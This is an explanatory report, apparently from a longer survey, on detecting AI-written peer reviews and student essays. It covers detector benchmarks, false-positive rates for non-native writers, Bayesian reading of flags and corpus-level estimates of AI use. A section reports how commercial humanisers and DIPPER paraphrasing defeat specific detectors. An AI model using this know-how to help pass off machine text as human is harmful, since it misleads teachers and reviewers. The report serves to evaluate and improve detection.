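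*PeerPrism* has two weaknesses as a test of honest reviewers. Half of its papers are from 2023 and 2024, so some of the "human" reviews may already contain AI text. It also has no reviews with AI ideas and human wording, such as a reviewer would produce by restating a chatbot's assessment in their own words. A rule that opinions must come from the reviewer forbids this, but a detector that relies on wording would have little chance of finding it.

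*CoCoNUTS* tries to train a detector to ignore wording. Its 315,535 reviews cover six combinations of human and AI writing, grouped into three classes by the source of the content. "Human" includes human reviews that were left unchanged, polished by a model, or translated by a model into Chinese and back. "Mix" contains human reviews that a model trimmed and then extended with points from the paper under review. "AI" contains AI-written reviews, some of which another model paraphrased.

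The detector, CoCoDet, learns four tasks at once. Its main task is to classify a review as "Human", "Mix" or "AI". It also learns to identify who supplied the content, which family of models supplied the final wording, and which of the six ways of working produced the review. If Llama wrote a review and Gemini paraphrased it, the correct answers are Llama for content and Gemini for wording, so the detector cannot get both right by recognising a single style. Confusing "Human" with "AI" counts as the worst mistake in training. For a human review, the "Human" score must exceed the "Mix" score by at least 0.25 and the "AI" score by at least 0.5.

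CoCoDet reached a macro-F1 of 98.24%. The published version of *CoCoNUTS* (2026) reports that CoCoDet misjudged 3.89% of the polished reviews, compared with 7.84% for the best competing detector. Its error rate for the whole "Human" class was 1.31%. Polished reviews make up a third of that class, so they account for nearly all of its false positives, as they did for Pangram.

It is unclear how much CoCoDet relies on content. When the researchers removed the task of identifying the source of the content, the macro-F1 fell by only half a percentage point. The test reviews also came from the same models as the training reviews, and the random split allowed different versions of one human review to appear in both sets. CoCoDet was built on ModernBERT, the type of transformer used in the detector that failed badly on unfamiliar student essays in Thorat and Caines's experiment. CoCoDet may not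 fail in the same way, but its results on familiar material are weak evidence of how well it would detect text from new models.

Sem-Detect, which compares a review's claims with those in AI reviews of the same paper, also has a category for polished reviews. Duarte and colleagues told four models to polish their human reviews while preserving every judgement and adding nothing, which produced 12,332 polished reviews. Sem-Detect labelled fewer than 3.5% of these as AI-written. Unlike the *CoCoNUTS* researchers, Duarte and colleagues kept all the reviews of any one paper in either the training set or the test set, so Sem-Detect was never tested on another version of a review it was trained on.

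A reviewer might also write some points and have a chatbot supply others. *MixRevDetect* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) judges each point separately. Its program removes the end of a point and has GPT-4o complete it, with the paper under review as context. If the completion is close in meaning to the original ending, the point is probably AI-written. Removing 70% of each point worked best, with an F1 score of 88.9%. About 12% of the points the program flagged were human-written.

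That is too many to justify an accusation, and the test was easier than the real task. The points came from reviews written entirely by a person or entirely by GPT-4o, so the program never had to classify a point that a person had made and a model had reworded. GPT-4o also wrote the AI points and the completions, which should have made them unusually similar.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

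The best detectors in these studies have almost the same error rate on polished reviews: 3.1% for Pangram, 3.4% for GPTZero, under 3.5% for Sem-Detect and 3.89% for CoCoDet. *CoCoNUTS* calls its rate low because the best competitor's was twice as high, while Saha and colleagues call theirs unacceptable because each error could lead to an accusation of misconduct. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about how many false accusations a conference can tolerate.

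Fast-DetectGPT flagged 4.6% of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' test but 62.8% of the rewritten ones in *PeerPrism*, probably mainly because the thresholds differed. Saha and colleagues set theirs to flag almost no human reviews, and it caught about 70% of AI-written ones. The threshold in *PeerPrism* flagged 9.5% of human reviews and caught 89% of AI-written ones. Polished reviews typically score between human and AI-written ones, so catching more AI-written reviews also meant flagging many more polished ones. The prompts differed too, since Saha and colleagues mostly asked for better grammar and clarity, while Sadeghian and colleagues asked for a rewrite in a new style.

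Thresholds also help explain why reference reviews worked well in *PeerPrism* but poorly for Saha and colleagues, who generated 45 reference reviews for each paper with three models and trained a classifier on a suspect review's similarity to each. Using cosine similarity between whole reviews, the classifier caught 98.5% of AI-written reviews from basic prompts but also flagged 8.2% of polished reviews and 4.0% of human ones. Anchor, in *PeerPrism*, caught 88.9% of AI-written reviews and flagged about 1% of the rewritten and human ones. When Saha and colleagues compared key points or short passages instead of whole reviews, their classifier flagged only 4.0% to 4.4% of polished reviews. Similarity fell steadily as the human share of the work grew, but the groups overlapped too much to judge a single review reliably.

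Error rates also depend on which models produced the text. CoCoDet and Sem-Detect achieved their low error rates on text from the same models that supplied their training examples, whereas Saha and colleagues tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, without modifying them. Their own classifier beat both products on text from models it had been trained on but lost that advantage on some other models, and conference organisers don't know which models their reviewers will use.

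The studies differ on what counts as a violation. Saha and colleagues include reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes, so they count it as a success that Pangram labels 92.6% of these reviews "AI". Sadeghian and colleagues treat the ideas in a review as human if a model wrote it from a person's extracted ideas, so a similar rate for Fast-DetectGPT is a failure. In *CoCoNUTS*, the closest class for such reviews is "Mix". Before comparing these figures, a conference would have to decide whether it objects to AI-written sentences when the judgements are the reviewer's own.

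### Student essays

The 3% rate does not carry over directly to essays because, as Saha and colleagues point out, it is a rate per window. If windows in essays had the same rate, and errors in different windows were independent, about 26% of polished ten-window essays would have at least one flagged window. Only about one in seven million would have more than half of their windows flagged. But one student wrote all ten windows and one model polished them, so the errors are unlikely to be independent, and the share of essays with most of their windows flagged could be much higher.

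In *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) studied essays written with varying amounts of AI help. Their dataset, GEDE, contains 916 human essays from American schools, British universities and an online forum, and more than 12,500 essays produced by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and a paraphrasing model. Some of the produced essays are fully AI-written, while others are human essays that a model corrected or rewrote, or essays that it wrote from a summary of a student's text. Gehring and Paaßen leave it to teachers to decide how much help is acceptable, and they measured how each choice affects a detector.

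The table gives the AUC for each choice. Essays up to the named level count as acceptable, and the detector should flag the rest.

| Most AI help allowed | Fast-DetectGPT | DetectGPT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.930 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| Correcting grammar and language | 0.891 | 0.838 | 0.768 |
| Rewriting the student's text | 0.901 | 0.814 | 0.711 |
| Writing from a summary of the student's text | 0.778 | 0.682 | 0.631 |
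| Writing from the summary and the question | 0.724 | 0.623 | 0.588 |

Gehring and Paaßen trained a RoBERTa classifier on human essays and fully AI-written ones. It is the best of the three detectors when AI use is banned entirely and the worst under every other rule. Its training data included no edited human essays, and it often gave such essays high AI scores. Fast-DetectGPT works much better on essays that AI has corrected or rewritten. All three do badly once teachers accept essays that AI wrote from a student's summary, because the detector must then separate two groups of essays whose wording comes entirely from a model.

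The detectors' F1 scores fell steeply when Gehring and Paaßen kept the false positive rate below 10%, a limit far looser than any university should accept. They conclude that current detectors are unsuitable for education.

That conclusion applies more clearly to the free detectors than to the commercial ones. Cost limited the GPTZero test to 569 essays, on which GPTZero's AUC was 0.90 and Fast-DetectGPT's was 0.95. GPTZero also almost never labeled these essays "Mixed", whereas its January 2026 version gave that label to most of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' test. GPTZero probably changed between the two tests, though the difference between essays and reviews may also matter. GEDE's essays are also short, at most about 320 words, and another model wrote the summaries used in place of a student's notes.

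Lucky Atamhenwan tested Turnitin on 81 essays and found that it often overestimated the share of AI text when a model had written 15% to 40% of the words, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). It consistently underestimated the share in essays with 70% to 100% AI text. These errors may make light and heavy AI use look more alike than they are.

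Turnitin's use of overlapping segments may partly explain this, because a few AI sentences could raise the scores of the human sentences around them. In a mostly AI-written essay, the human passages could lower the scores of nearby AI sentences.

Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that essays with more AI text did get higher scores, and that real submissions might give different results from a small set of artificially mixed documents. Atamhenwan, who teaches at Central Queensland University and founded an AI company, recommends treating a score, especially one above 60%, as one indicator among several. The test used essays that mixed human and AI passages, so it doesn't show how Turnitin scores a human essay that a model has polished throughout.

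### Humanised text

A humaniser rewrites AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. Saha and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-polished reviews through a widely used commercial humaniser. The table shows the share of reviews each detector flagged before and after. For Pangram and GPTZero, it again counts only reviews labelled "AI".

| Detector | AI-written, before | AI-written, after | AI-polished, before | AI-polished, after |
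|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 100% | 44.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 65.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| LogLikelihood | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 51.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Humanising the reviews made the free detectors useless, while its effect on the commercial ones varied. Pangram labelled 44.6% of the humanised AI-written reviews "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed", so it still detected AI involvement in 92.8% of them. That would catch most offenders under a full ban, but more than half would escape under a rule that allows polishing and punishes only reviews labelled "AI". GPTZero kept most of its ability to detect AI-written reviews, but it also flagged two-thirds of the polished reviews after humanising.

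A reviewer who polished a review with AI within the rules, then ran it through a humaniser for fear of a false accusation, would be about twenty times as likely to get an "AI" label from GPTZero as without the humaniser. It is debatable whether that label would be a false positive, because a humaniser is itself an AI tool that rewrites the text, and a rule that allows AI only for grammar and clarity may not permit it.

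The effect also depends on the humaniser. Gehring and Paaßen ran their AI-written essays through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built to fool detectors. DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 and RoBERTa's from 0.95 to 0.91, but Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 0.98 to nearly 1.00. DIPPER is a language model too, and its output was evidently more predictable to Fast-DetectGPT than the original essays. A detector that resists one humaniser therefore may not resist another.

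Detectors that use the paper under review may be harder to fool, because rewording a criticism doesn't change its substance. When Llama paraphrased the AI-written points in the *MixRevDetect* test to sound human, MixRevDetect's F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.83, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.70 to 0.43. However, paraphrasing by a general chatbot is a milder test than a commercial humaniser, and none of the detectors that judge a review's ideas were tested against the humaniser that defeated the free detectors.

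## How often are honest writers flagged, and what does one flag prove?

In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still used that figure to warn British universities. The best detectors now flag well under 1% of human texts from before ChatGPT, and the largest test on real applicants found no higher rate for non-native speakers. Other detectors on sale still do much worse. Even when the rate is very low, how much a flag proves against one person also depends on how common AI-written texts are.

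### The study behind the 61%

For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran two sets of essays through seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and ZeroGPT, in March 2023. The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, which people had written in 2020 or earlier for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The second was 88 essays from the ASAP collection by American eighth-graders, about 13 years old.

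Eighteen of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that the detectors were penalising a limited vocabulary. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT change the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and simplify those in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. The table shows the average share of essays that a detector flagged.

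| Essays | As written | After ChatGPT changed the words |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American eighth grade | 5.2% | 56.7% |

So in March 2023 a non-native speaker could make an honest essay look more human by having a chatbot edit it. Emi (2025) objects in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* that this test still counted the edited essays as human. The objection is fair for the second column but doesn't affect the first.

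The comparison group is a bigger weakness. The two sets of writers differed in age, task and country as well as first language, so the 56-point gap can't all be due to language. The editing experiment is better evidence because it changed the vocabulary but kept the writer and topic the same. Liang and colleagues also found lower perplexity in ICLR 2023 abstracts by authors working in countries where English is not the native language, but they didn't run the detectors on those abstracts. They acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old.

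### Replies and later tests

Turnitin was not among the seven. In *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, Adamson defended the company on the ground that all 91 essays had fewer than 150 words, which is too short for Turnitin to score. Adamson tested shorter and longer texts by native and non-native writers, with up to 2,000 texts in each of the four groups. Above 300 words, the false positive rates for native and non-native writers did not differ significantly; Emi gives them as 1.3% and 1.4%. Between 150 and 300 words, the gap was larger, and the rates were significantly above Turnitin's target of 1%.

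*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say detectors were biased, though bias would not be surprising in those that use perplexity. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported that Quill.org and CommonLit had withdrawn their detector, AI Writing Check, because they thought generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect.

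In one later study, Jiang and colleagues at ETS trained their own detectors on GRE essays and found no gap between native and non-native writers. Hao cites the result as evidence that a carefully developed detector need not be biased. According to Emi, the study used around 2,000 samples from non-native speakers, and the detectors did well because such writers were well represented in the training data. But ETS built these detectors for its own exam, and the study didn't test the products that universities buy.

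Several people have since run newer detectors on the original 91 essays.

| Detector | TOEFL essays wrongly flagged | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors of March 2023, average | 61.2% | Liang and colleagues |
| Plagramme, 2025 | 23.1% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| GPTZero | 1.1%, and 6.6% "possible AI content" | GPTZero |
| Pangram | 0% | Pangram |

The two lowest figures come from the companies themselves, and even a detector that flags none of 91 essays could wrongly flag about 3% of such essays overall. The Plagramme figure comes from an independent study. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that this commercial detector flagged 21 of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the gap was smaller than in 2023 but still there. Low perplexity does not seem to be the cause this time, because Plagramme's scores barely correlated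 with how predictable the essays were.

Their main experiment was in Czech, where they found no consistent bias. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by learners of Czech and 1% of essays by Czech schoolchildren. Among advanced writers, it flagged none of 29 essays by learners and one of 29 by native speakers. Learners' essays were also less predictable to a language model than native speakers' essays, the reverse of the pattern in English. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. Learners' writing became more predictable as they improved. If that holds elsewhere, a perplexity-based detector is more likely to wrongly flag a careful advanced learner than a beginner.

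The same experiment shows how a formatting difference can make an unbiased classifier look biased. The researchers trained their own classifier, which flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's. They then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained a special character, the non-breaking space. When they replaced it with an ordinary space, the classifier flagged 57.6% of the schoolchildren's essays, more than the learners'.

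The most realistic evidence comes from university applications. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, GPTZero labelled at least one essay "AI" with high confidence for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram labelled at least one "AI" for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, but with so few false flags they could have detected only a large difference. The low rates also depend on the strict labels, since GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

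Pangram's own, larger test used 25,021 texts by learners of English. Emi reports a false positive rate of 0.032%, or eight flags, and calls this not significantly higher than the company's general rate of 0.01%. But at 0.01% we would expect two or three flags, and eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 240 such tests. Pangram probably flags learners a little more often than other people, but one in 3,000 is still very low.

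*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), however, cites a study of sixteen detectors by Stowe and colleagues (2026), in which essays by learners of English were labelled machine-written more often. Evidently only some detectors have this bias, so a university has to check the one it uses. The ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales found that one university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026).

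There is much less evidence about other groups. *BAID* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing detectors across different types of writers and text, including dialects and levels of formality. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) studied autistic writers, but it used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2 text, so it is weak evidence about the products available in 2026.

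### Thirteen free detectors on the same manuscripts

*Style as a Confound* uses far more human text than any of these studies. It draws on 104,752 manuscripts from Wordvice, a company whose native-speaking editors correct manuscripts for non-native authors. The manuscripts date from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers ran 13 free detectors on the original and edited versions of each. The table shows the share that eight of the detectors flagged, and every flag is a false positive.

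| Detector | Original manuscript | After a human editor |
|---|---|---|
| LogLikelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(The paper's main results give somewhat different rates for the same years, such as 88.3% for RADAR on the originals.)

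Much of the range from 0.1% to nearly 100% comes from the thresholds. The researchers converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without calibrating any detector on human text. For LogLikelihood, 0.5 on that scale corresponds to an average log-likelihood of −5, or a perplexity of about 148. Almost any fluent English is more predictable than that. Even the invented sentence "The paper is oddly gripping", with its average of −3.36, would count as AI-written.

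The study also has no native writers for comparison, so it can't show that these detectors treat non-native authors worse than others. RoBERTa may not, because it seems to flag nearly everyone. Jabarian and Imas ran what appears to be the same OpenAI detector on news, novels, reviews and other everyday texts, and at the same cut-off of 0.5 it flagged 95% of the human-written ones.

The low figure for Binoculars is also uncertain. In the original method, low ratios indicate machine text, but the conversion formula in *Style as a Confound* turns a higher ratio into a higher AI score. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio first, they flagged only the texts with the most human-looking scores. A low rate is still plausible, because Binoculars flagged only six of about 35,000 human reviews in Gen-Review.

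Comparing the two versions of each manuscript is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same. Human editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more manuscripts and MAGE flag fewer. The more the editor had changed, the larger the effect on MAGE's scores. Paying a person to correct a manuscript breaks no rule about AI, but it can make a researcher more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. None of the 13 detectors is a commercial product, so these results don't carry over to GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin.

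### False positives on old texts, flag rates on new ones

Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate only on texts written before ChatGPT. People often confuse this rate with the flag rate, which is the share of later texts that a detector flags and so includes correct detections as well as errors.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) addresses both questions using 642 published abstracts from four fields, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. It counts an abstract as flagged if Pangram or GPTZero gave it a score of at least 0.5.

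| Field | 2013–15, both detectors | 2023–25, Pangram | 2023–25, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 0% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 0% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 0% | 26.6% | 15.2% |
| All four | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |

Only the 0% figures are false positive rates. They come from 306 abstracts, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. As Karr and colleagues point out, the 14.9% and 8.9% figures are flag rates, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI.

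They nevertheless take the differences between fields as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines, and they link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. The old abstracts are evidence against this. If theological prose alone made Pangram flag a quarter of abstracts, Pangram should have flagged about 20 of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged none. The simplest explanation for the change is that theologians and political scientists now use AI for their abstracts more than chemists do, though human style may also have drifted, as Ren and colleagues found in other abstracts. The correlation with long words doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers calculated it on human abstracts and AI rewrites together.

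Detectors may still be somewhat more sensitive in some fields than in others. When Gemini rewrote the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92.4% of those in theology and 73.7% of those in chemistry. If AI use were equal in both fields, that difference would give theology about 1.25 times as many flags as chemistry, but the actual ratio was nearly 13.

Al Ali and colleagues saw a smaller rise of the same kind. Plagramme flagged 4% of sampled Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025. They say the 11% may reflect real AI use.

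### From a flag to a probability

A false positive rate doesn't give a disciplinary panel the number it needs, which is the chance that AI wrote a text, given that the detector flagged it. Bayes' theorem supplies that number:

P(AI-written | flagged) = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and b is the base rate. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 2,000 are AI-written, a base rate of 20%. A detector with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 1,940 of the AI-written essays and 8 of the 8,000 human-written essays. Of the 1,948 flagged essays, 99.6% are AI-written. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

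| Base rate | False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Other essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,940 | 8 | 99.6% |
| 20% | 3% | 1,940 | 240 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 97 | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 3% | 97 | 297 | 25% |

The detector catches 97% of AI-written essays in every row. In the last row, three out of four people it flags are innocent. A false positive rate of 3% is plausible, since Pangram and GPTZero had about that rate on AI-polished peer reviews, but a whole group would have that rate only if every honest writer in it polished with AI.

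The chance that a flagged student is innocent depends on how likely AI use was before anyone ran the detector, as well as on the detector's error rates. A panel would therefore be wrong to read a false positive rate of 0.1% as a one in a thousand chance of innocence. A flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 970 at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 32 at 3%. Suppose a student's earlier work and supervised exams give a teacher so little reason for suspicion that the teacher would put the chance of an AI-written essay at one in a thousand. After a flag from the detector with the 0.1% false positive rate, that chance rises to 49%.

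Humanisers make a flag weaker evidence of cheating because they reduce the number of cheats the detector catches but not the number of honest people it flags. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-rewritten abstracts through the humaniser Undetectable AI, Pangram flagged only 3.4% of the recent ones. If every cheat in the first row of the table used a tool that effective, the detector would catch 68 of them, and the share of flagged essays that are AI-written would fall from 99.6% to 89%. At a false positive rate of 3%, it would fall to 22%. Other humanisers are less effective against Pangram. When Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT, Pangram missed at most 5% of the AI texts in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

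Karr and colleagues worry most about the incentive this creates. They had Gemini improve the prose of human-written abstracts, and before any humanising, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older abstracts and 80% for the recent ones. Someone who rewrites a text with AI and stops there is therefore far more likely to be flagged than someone who also pays for a humaniser. However, their prompt went beyond correcting grammar and asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes. Many rules that allow polishing would forbid this.

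A detector with a low overall false positive rate can still be unfair to one group of writers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 essays come from non-native speakers, that 20% of the essays in each group are AI-written, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of native speakers' honest essays and 2% of non-native speakers' honest essays. The overall false positive rate is only 0.29%, but 16 of the 23 false flags fall on non-native speakers, who submitted a tenth of the essays. A flagged essay has a 99.6% chance of being AI-written if it comes from a native speaker and a 92% chance if it comes from a non-native speaker, so a panel should not treat the two flags as equal evidence.

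### Several essays by one person

An honest student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once grows with the number of essays they write. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten essays and 33% over a degree with 40 essays. If the rate is 0.1%, the chances are 1% and 4%.

A detector's errors on one student's essays are probably not independent. A student who writes in short, standard sentences this term will probably do so next term, usually in the same subject and with the same first language, so whatever led the detector to misjudge one essay is likely to be present in the next. The table compares three ways a detector could make 100 false flags among 1,000 honest students who write ten essays each, an average error rate of 1%.

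| How the errors fall | Students with at least one flag | Students with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every student has a 1% risk per essay | 96 | 4 |
| 100 students have a 10% risk, the rest none | 65 | 26 |
| The detector flags 10 students every time | 10 | 10 |

When false flags cluster on the same students, fewer honest students are ever accused, but those who are accused are more likely to be accused again. This matters because a panel will naturally treat a second flag as confirmation. If errors were independent, a second flag would be strong evidence, because an honest student's next essay would have only a 1% chance of being flagged. In the second row, that chance is 10% for an honest student who already has a flag. In the last row, a second flag adds no evidence. A more useful check would be to run the same detector on something the student wrote under supervision. If it flags that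 too, it is probably reacting to the student's style.

A second detector doesn't guarantee independent evidence either. If the seven detectors in the 2023 study had erred independently, they would have unanimously flagged at most about three of the 91 TOEFL essays. They unanimously flagged 18. Agreement is stronger evidence when detectors work differently. Al Ali and colleagues found only a weak correlation between Plagramme's scores and those of the classifiers they had trained.

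The admissions essays show how false flags add up over several essays, but not how often they fall on the same applicants. Isley and colleagues chose their detectors by the share of applicants falsely flagged at least once, which was 0.8% for GPTZero. Each applicant had five essays, so the average rate per essay must lie between 0.16%, if no applicant had more than one false flag, and 0.8%, if GPTZero flagged all five essays of the same few people. A vendor who quotes the rate per essay and a university that counts accused students could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of five and both be right.

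### Fixing the false positive rate first

Since the damage depends so much on the false positive rate, an institution can start by deciding the highest rate it will accept, such as 0.5%. Jabarian and Imas call this limit a policy cap. The institution then sets each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compares how many AI-written texts each detector misses.

This is fairer than comparing detectors at the same score, because a 0.7 from one company doesn't mean the same as a 0.7 from another. It also differs from a common method that sets the threshold where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. That method gives false positives and false negatives equal weight.

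The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each detector missed at three caps. The ranges cover the four language models that wrote the texts.

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

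GPTZero's results collapsed between the 1% and 0.5% caps because of how it scores texts. It gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, so it flagged the same 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Getting below 0.5% meant raising the threshold until it flagged nothing. GPTZero would therefore have looked excellent to a university that capped false flags at 1%, but a university with a 0.5% cap would have had to reject it. These results are for the 2025 versions, and all three companies may have changed their detectors since.

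Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on the false positive rate in education, partly because it would also protect students who use tools such as Grammarly. They leave the number to the institution, which can calculate it with the base-rate formula. Suppose a university wants at least 99% of the essays it flags to be AI-written, and its detector has a true positive rate of 97%. The false positive rate must then be no higher than 0.24% if 20% of essays are AI-written, or 0.01% if only 1% are.

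The test included no student essays and no separate figures for non-native speakers. A university that wanted to keep false positives among international students under its cap would have to calibrate a threshold on their essays. If that threshold differed from the one for other students, the university would have to use the higher of the two.

Small samples also limit how strict a cap anyone can check. The strictest cap Jabarian and Imas tried was 0.01%, and Pangram exceeded it with a single false flag among 1,992 human texts. To be reasonably sure that a detector meets a 0.01% cap, a university would need to test it on about 30,000 essays known to be human-written and get no flags.

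## How many essays and reviews are written with AI?

Detectors have labelled about a fifth of the reviews for one large conference as fully AI-written, and at least one essay from more than half of the applicants to an American master's programme. These figures can be roughly right even when many of the individual texts are impossible to judge. One false positive hardly changes a percentage, though it can ruin a student's year if it leads to an accusation. Researchers can also measure how often a method wrongly flags old human-written text and correct for it.

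### Measuring a collection without judging any text

Suppose a certain word appears in 0.1% of the sentences that people write in reviews and in 2% of those that a model writes. In a new collection of reviews, it appears in 0.4% of sentences. If α is the share of AI-written sentences in the collection, then

0.4% = (1 − α) × 0.1% + α × 2%

so α = 0.3 / 1.9, or about 16%.

The word is almost useless for judging a single sentence, because 98% of AI-written sentences don't contain it. In a collection of 100,000 sentences, about 400 would contain it. Chance would typically change that count by about 20, which would change the estimate of α by only one percentage point. In a collection of 1,000 sentences, the expected count is four, but chance could easily make it two or six. Those counts would put α at 5% or 26%, so the method needs a large collection.

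Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, extended this arithmetic to all the adjectives in conference reviews, apart from technical terms. (Weixin Liang also led the 2023 study of TOEFL essays.) They treated the observed sentences as a blend of two distributions:

(1 − α) × P + α × Q

P describes human-written sentences and Q describes AI-written ones. To get P(x), the probability of a sentence x under P, they multiplied one number for each adjective in the vocabulary. If the sentence contains the adjective, the number is the share of human sentences that contain it. If not, the number is 1 minus that share. Q(x) uses the shares among AI-written sentences instead. The estimate of α is the value that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the value that maximises

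L(α) = Σ log((1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α Q(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over every sentence xᵢ. This is called maximum likelihood. With only one word in the vocabulary, it gives the same 16%.

The formula incorrectly assumes that the adjectives in a sentence occur independently, so Liang and colleagues tested the method. They took the human shares from ICLR reviews for 2018 to 2022, and the AI shares from reviews that a language model wrote of real papers. They then mixed human reviews from ICLR 2023 with AI-written ones in known proportions, from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 1.8 percentage points of the true proportion. Labeling the texts one by one with a classifier and counting the labels gave errors of up to 6.2 points, even with the best classifier.

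In real reviews for ICLR, the estimated share of sentences written with AI rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. For NeurIPS it rose from 1.9% to 9.1%, and for the language-processing conference EMNLP it was 16.9% in 2023. Fifteen journals in the Nature portfolio showed no significant rise. The 1.6% and 1.9% roughly indicate the method's error, since hardly any reviewers could have used a chatbot before ChatGPT. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and lower in reviews that cited other papers.

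Liang and colleagues found that AI proofreading hardly changed their estimate, but that their method counted almost all of the text a model had expanded from a reviewer's outline. These figures therefore do not mean that ChatGPT wrote one ICLR review in ten, and Liang and colleagues did not believe that many reviewers were having it write entire reviews.

The method also depends on up-to-date examples of both human and AI writing. Suppose people start using the word in the example more often after reading AI text, and it now appears in 0.2% of their sentences. The observed 0.4% then implies an AI share of 11%, not 16%. If people's use of the word has not changed but newer models use it in only 1% of sentences, the share is 33%. Ren and colleagues saw the first kind of error on a large scale when they got an estimate of 15% AI text in abstracts from 2020 using a popular method.

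Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the mixture model to individual reviews. At ICLR 2025, 26.65% of reviews had an estimated AI share above 15%, nearly double the previous year's figure. Many of these estimates must be rough because a single review has few sentences, and a review in which a model wrote one sentence in five would count toward the 26.65%. Some estimates for earlier years appear to disagree because some count reviews and others count sentences. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites a finding that reviewers used AI assistance for at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. That is compatible with the figure of 10.6% of sentences, because an AI-assisted review can contain many sentences that the reviewer wrote.

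### Newer estimates

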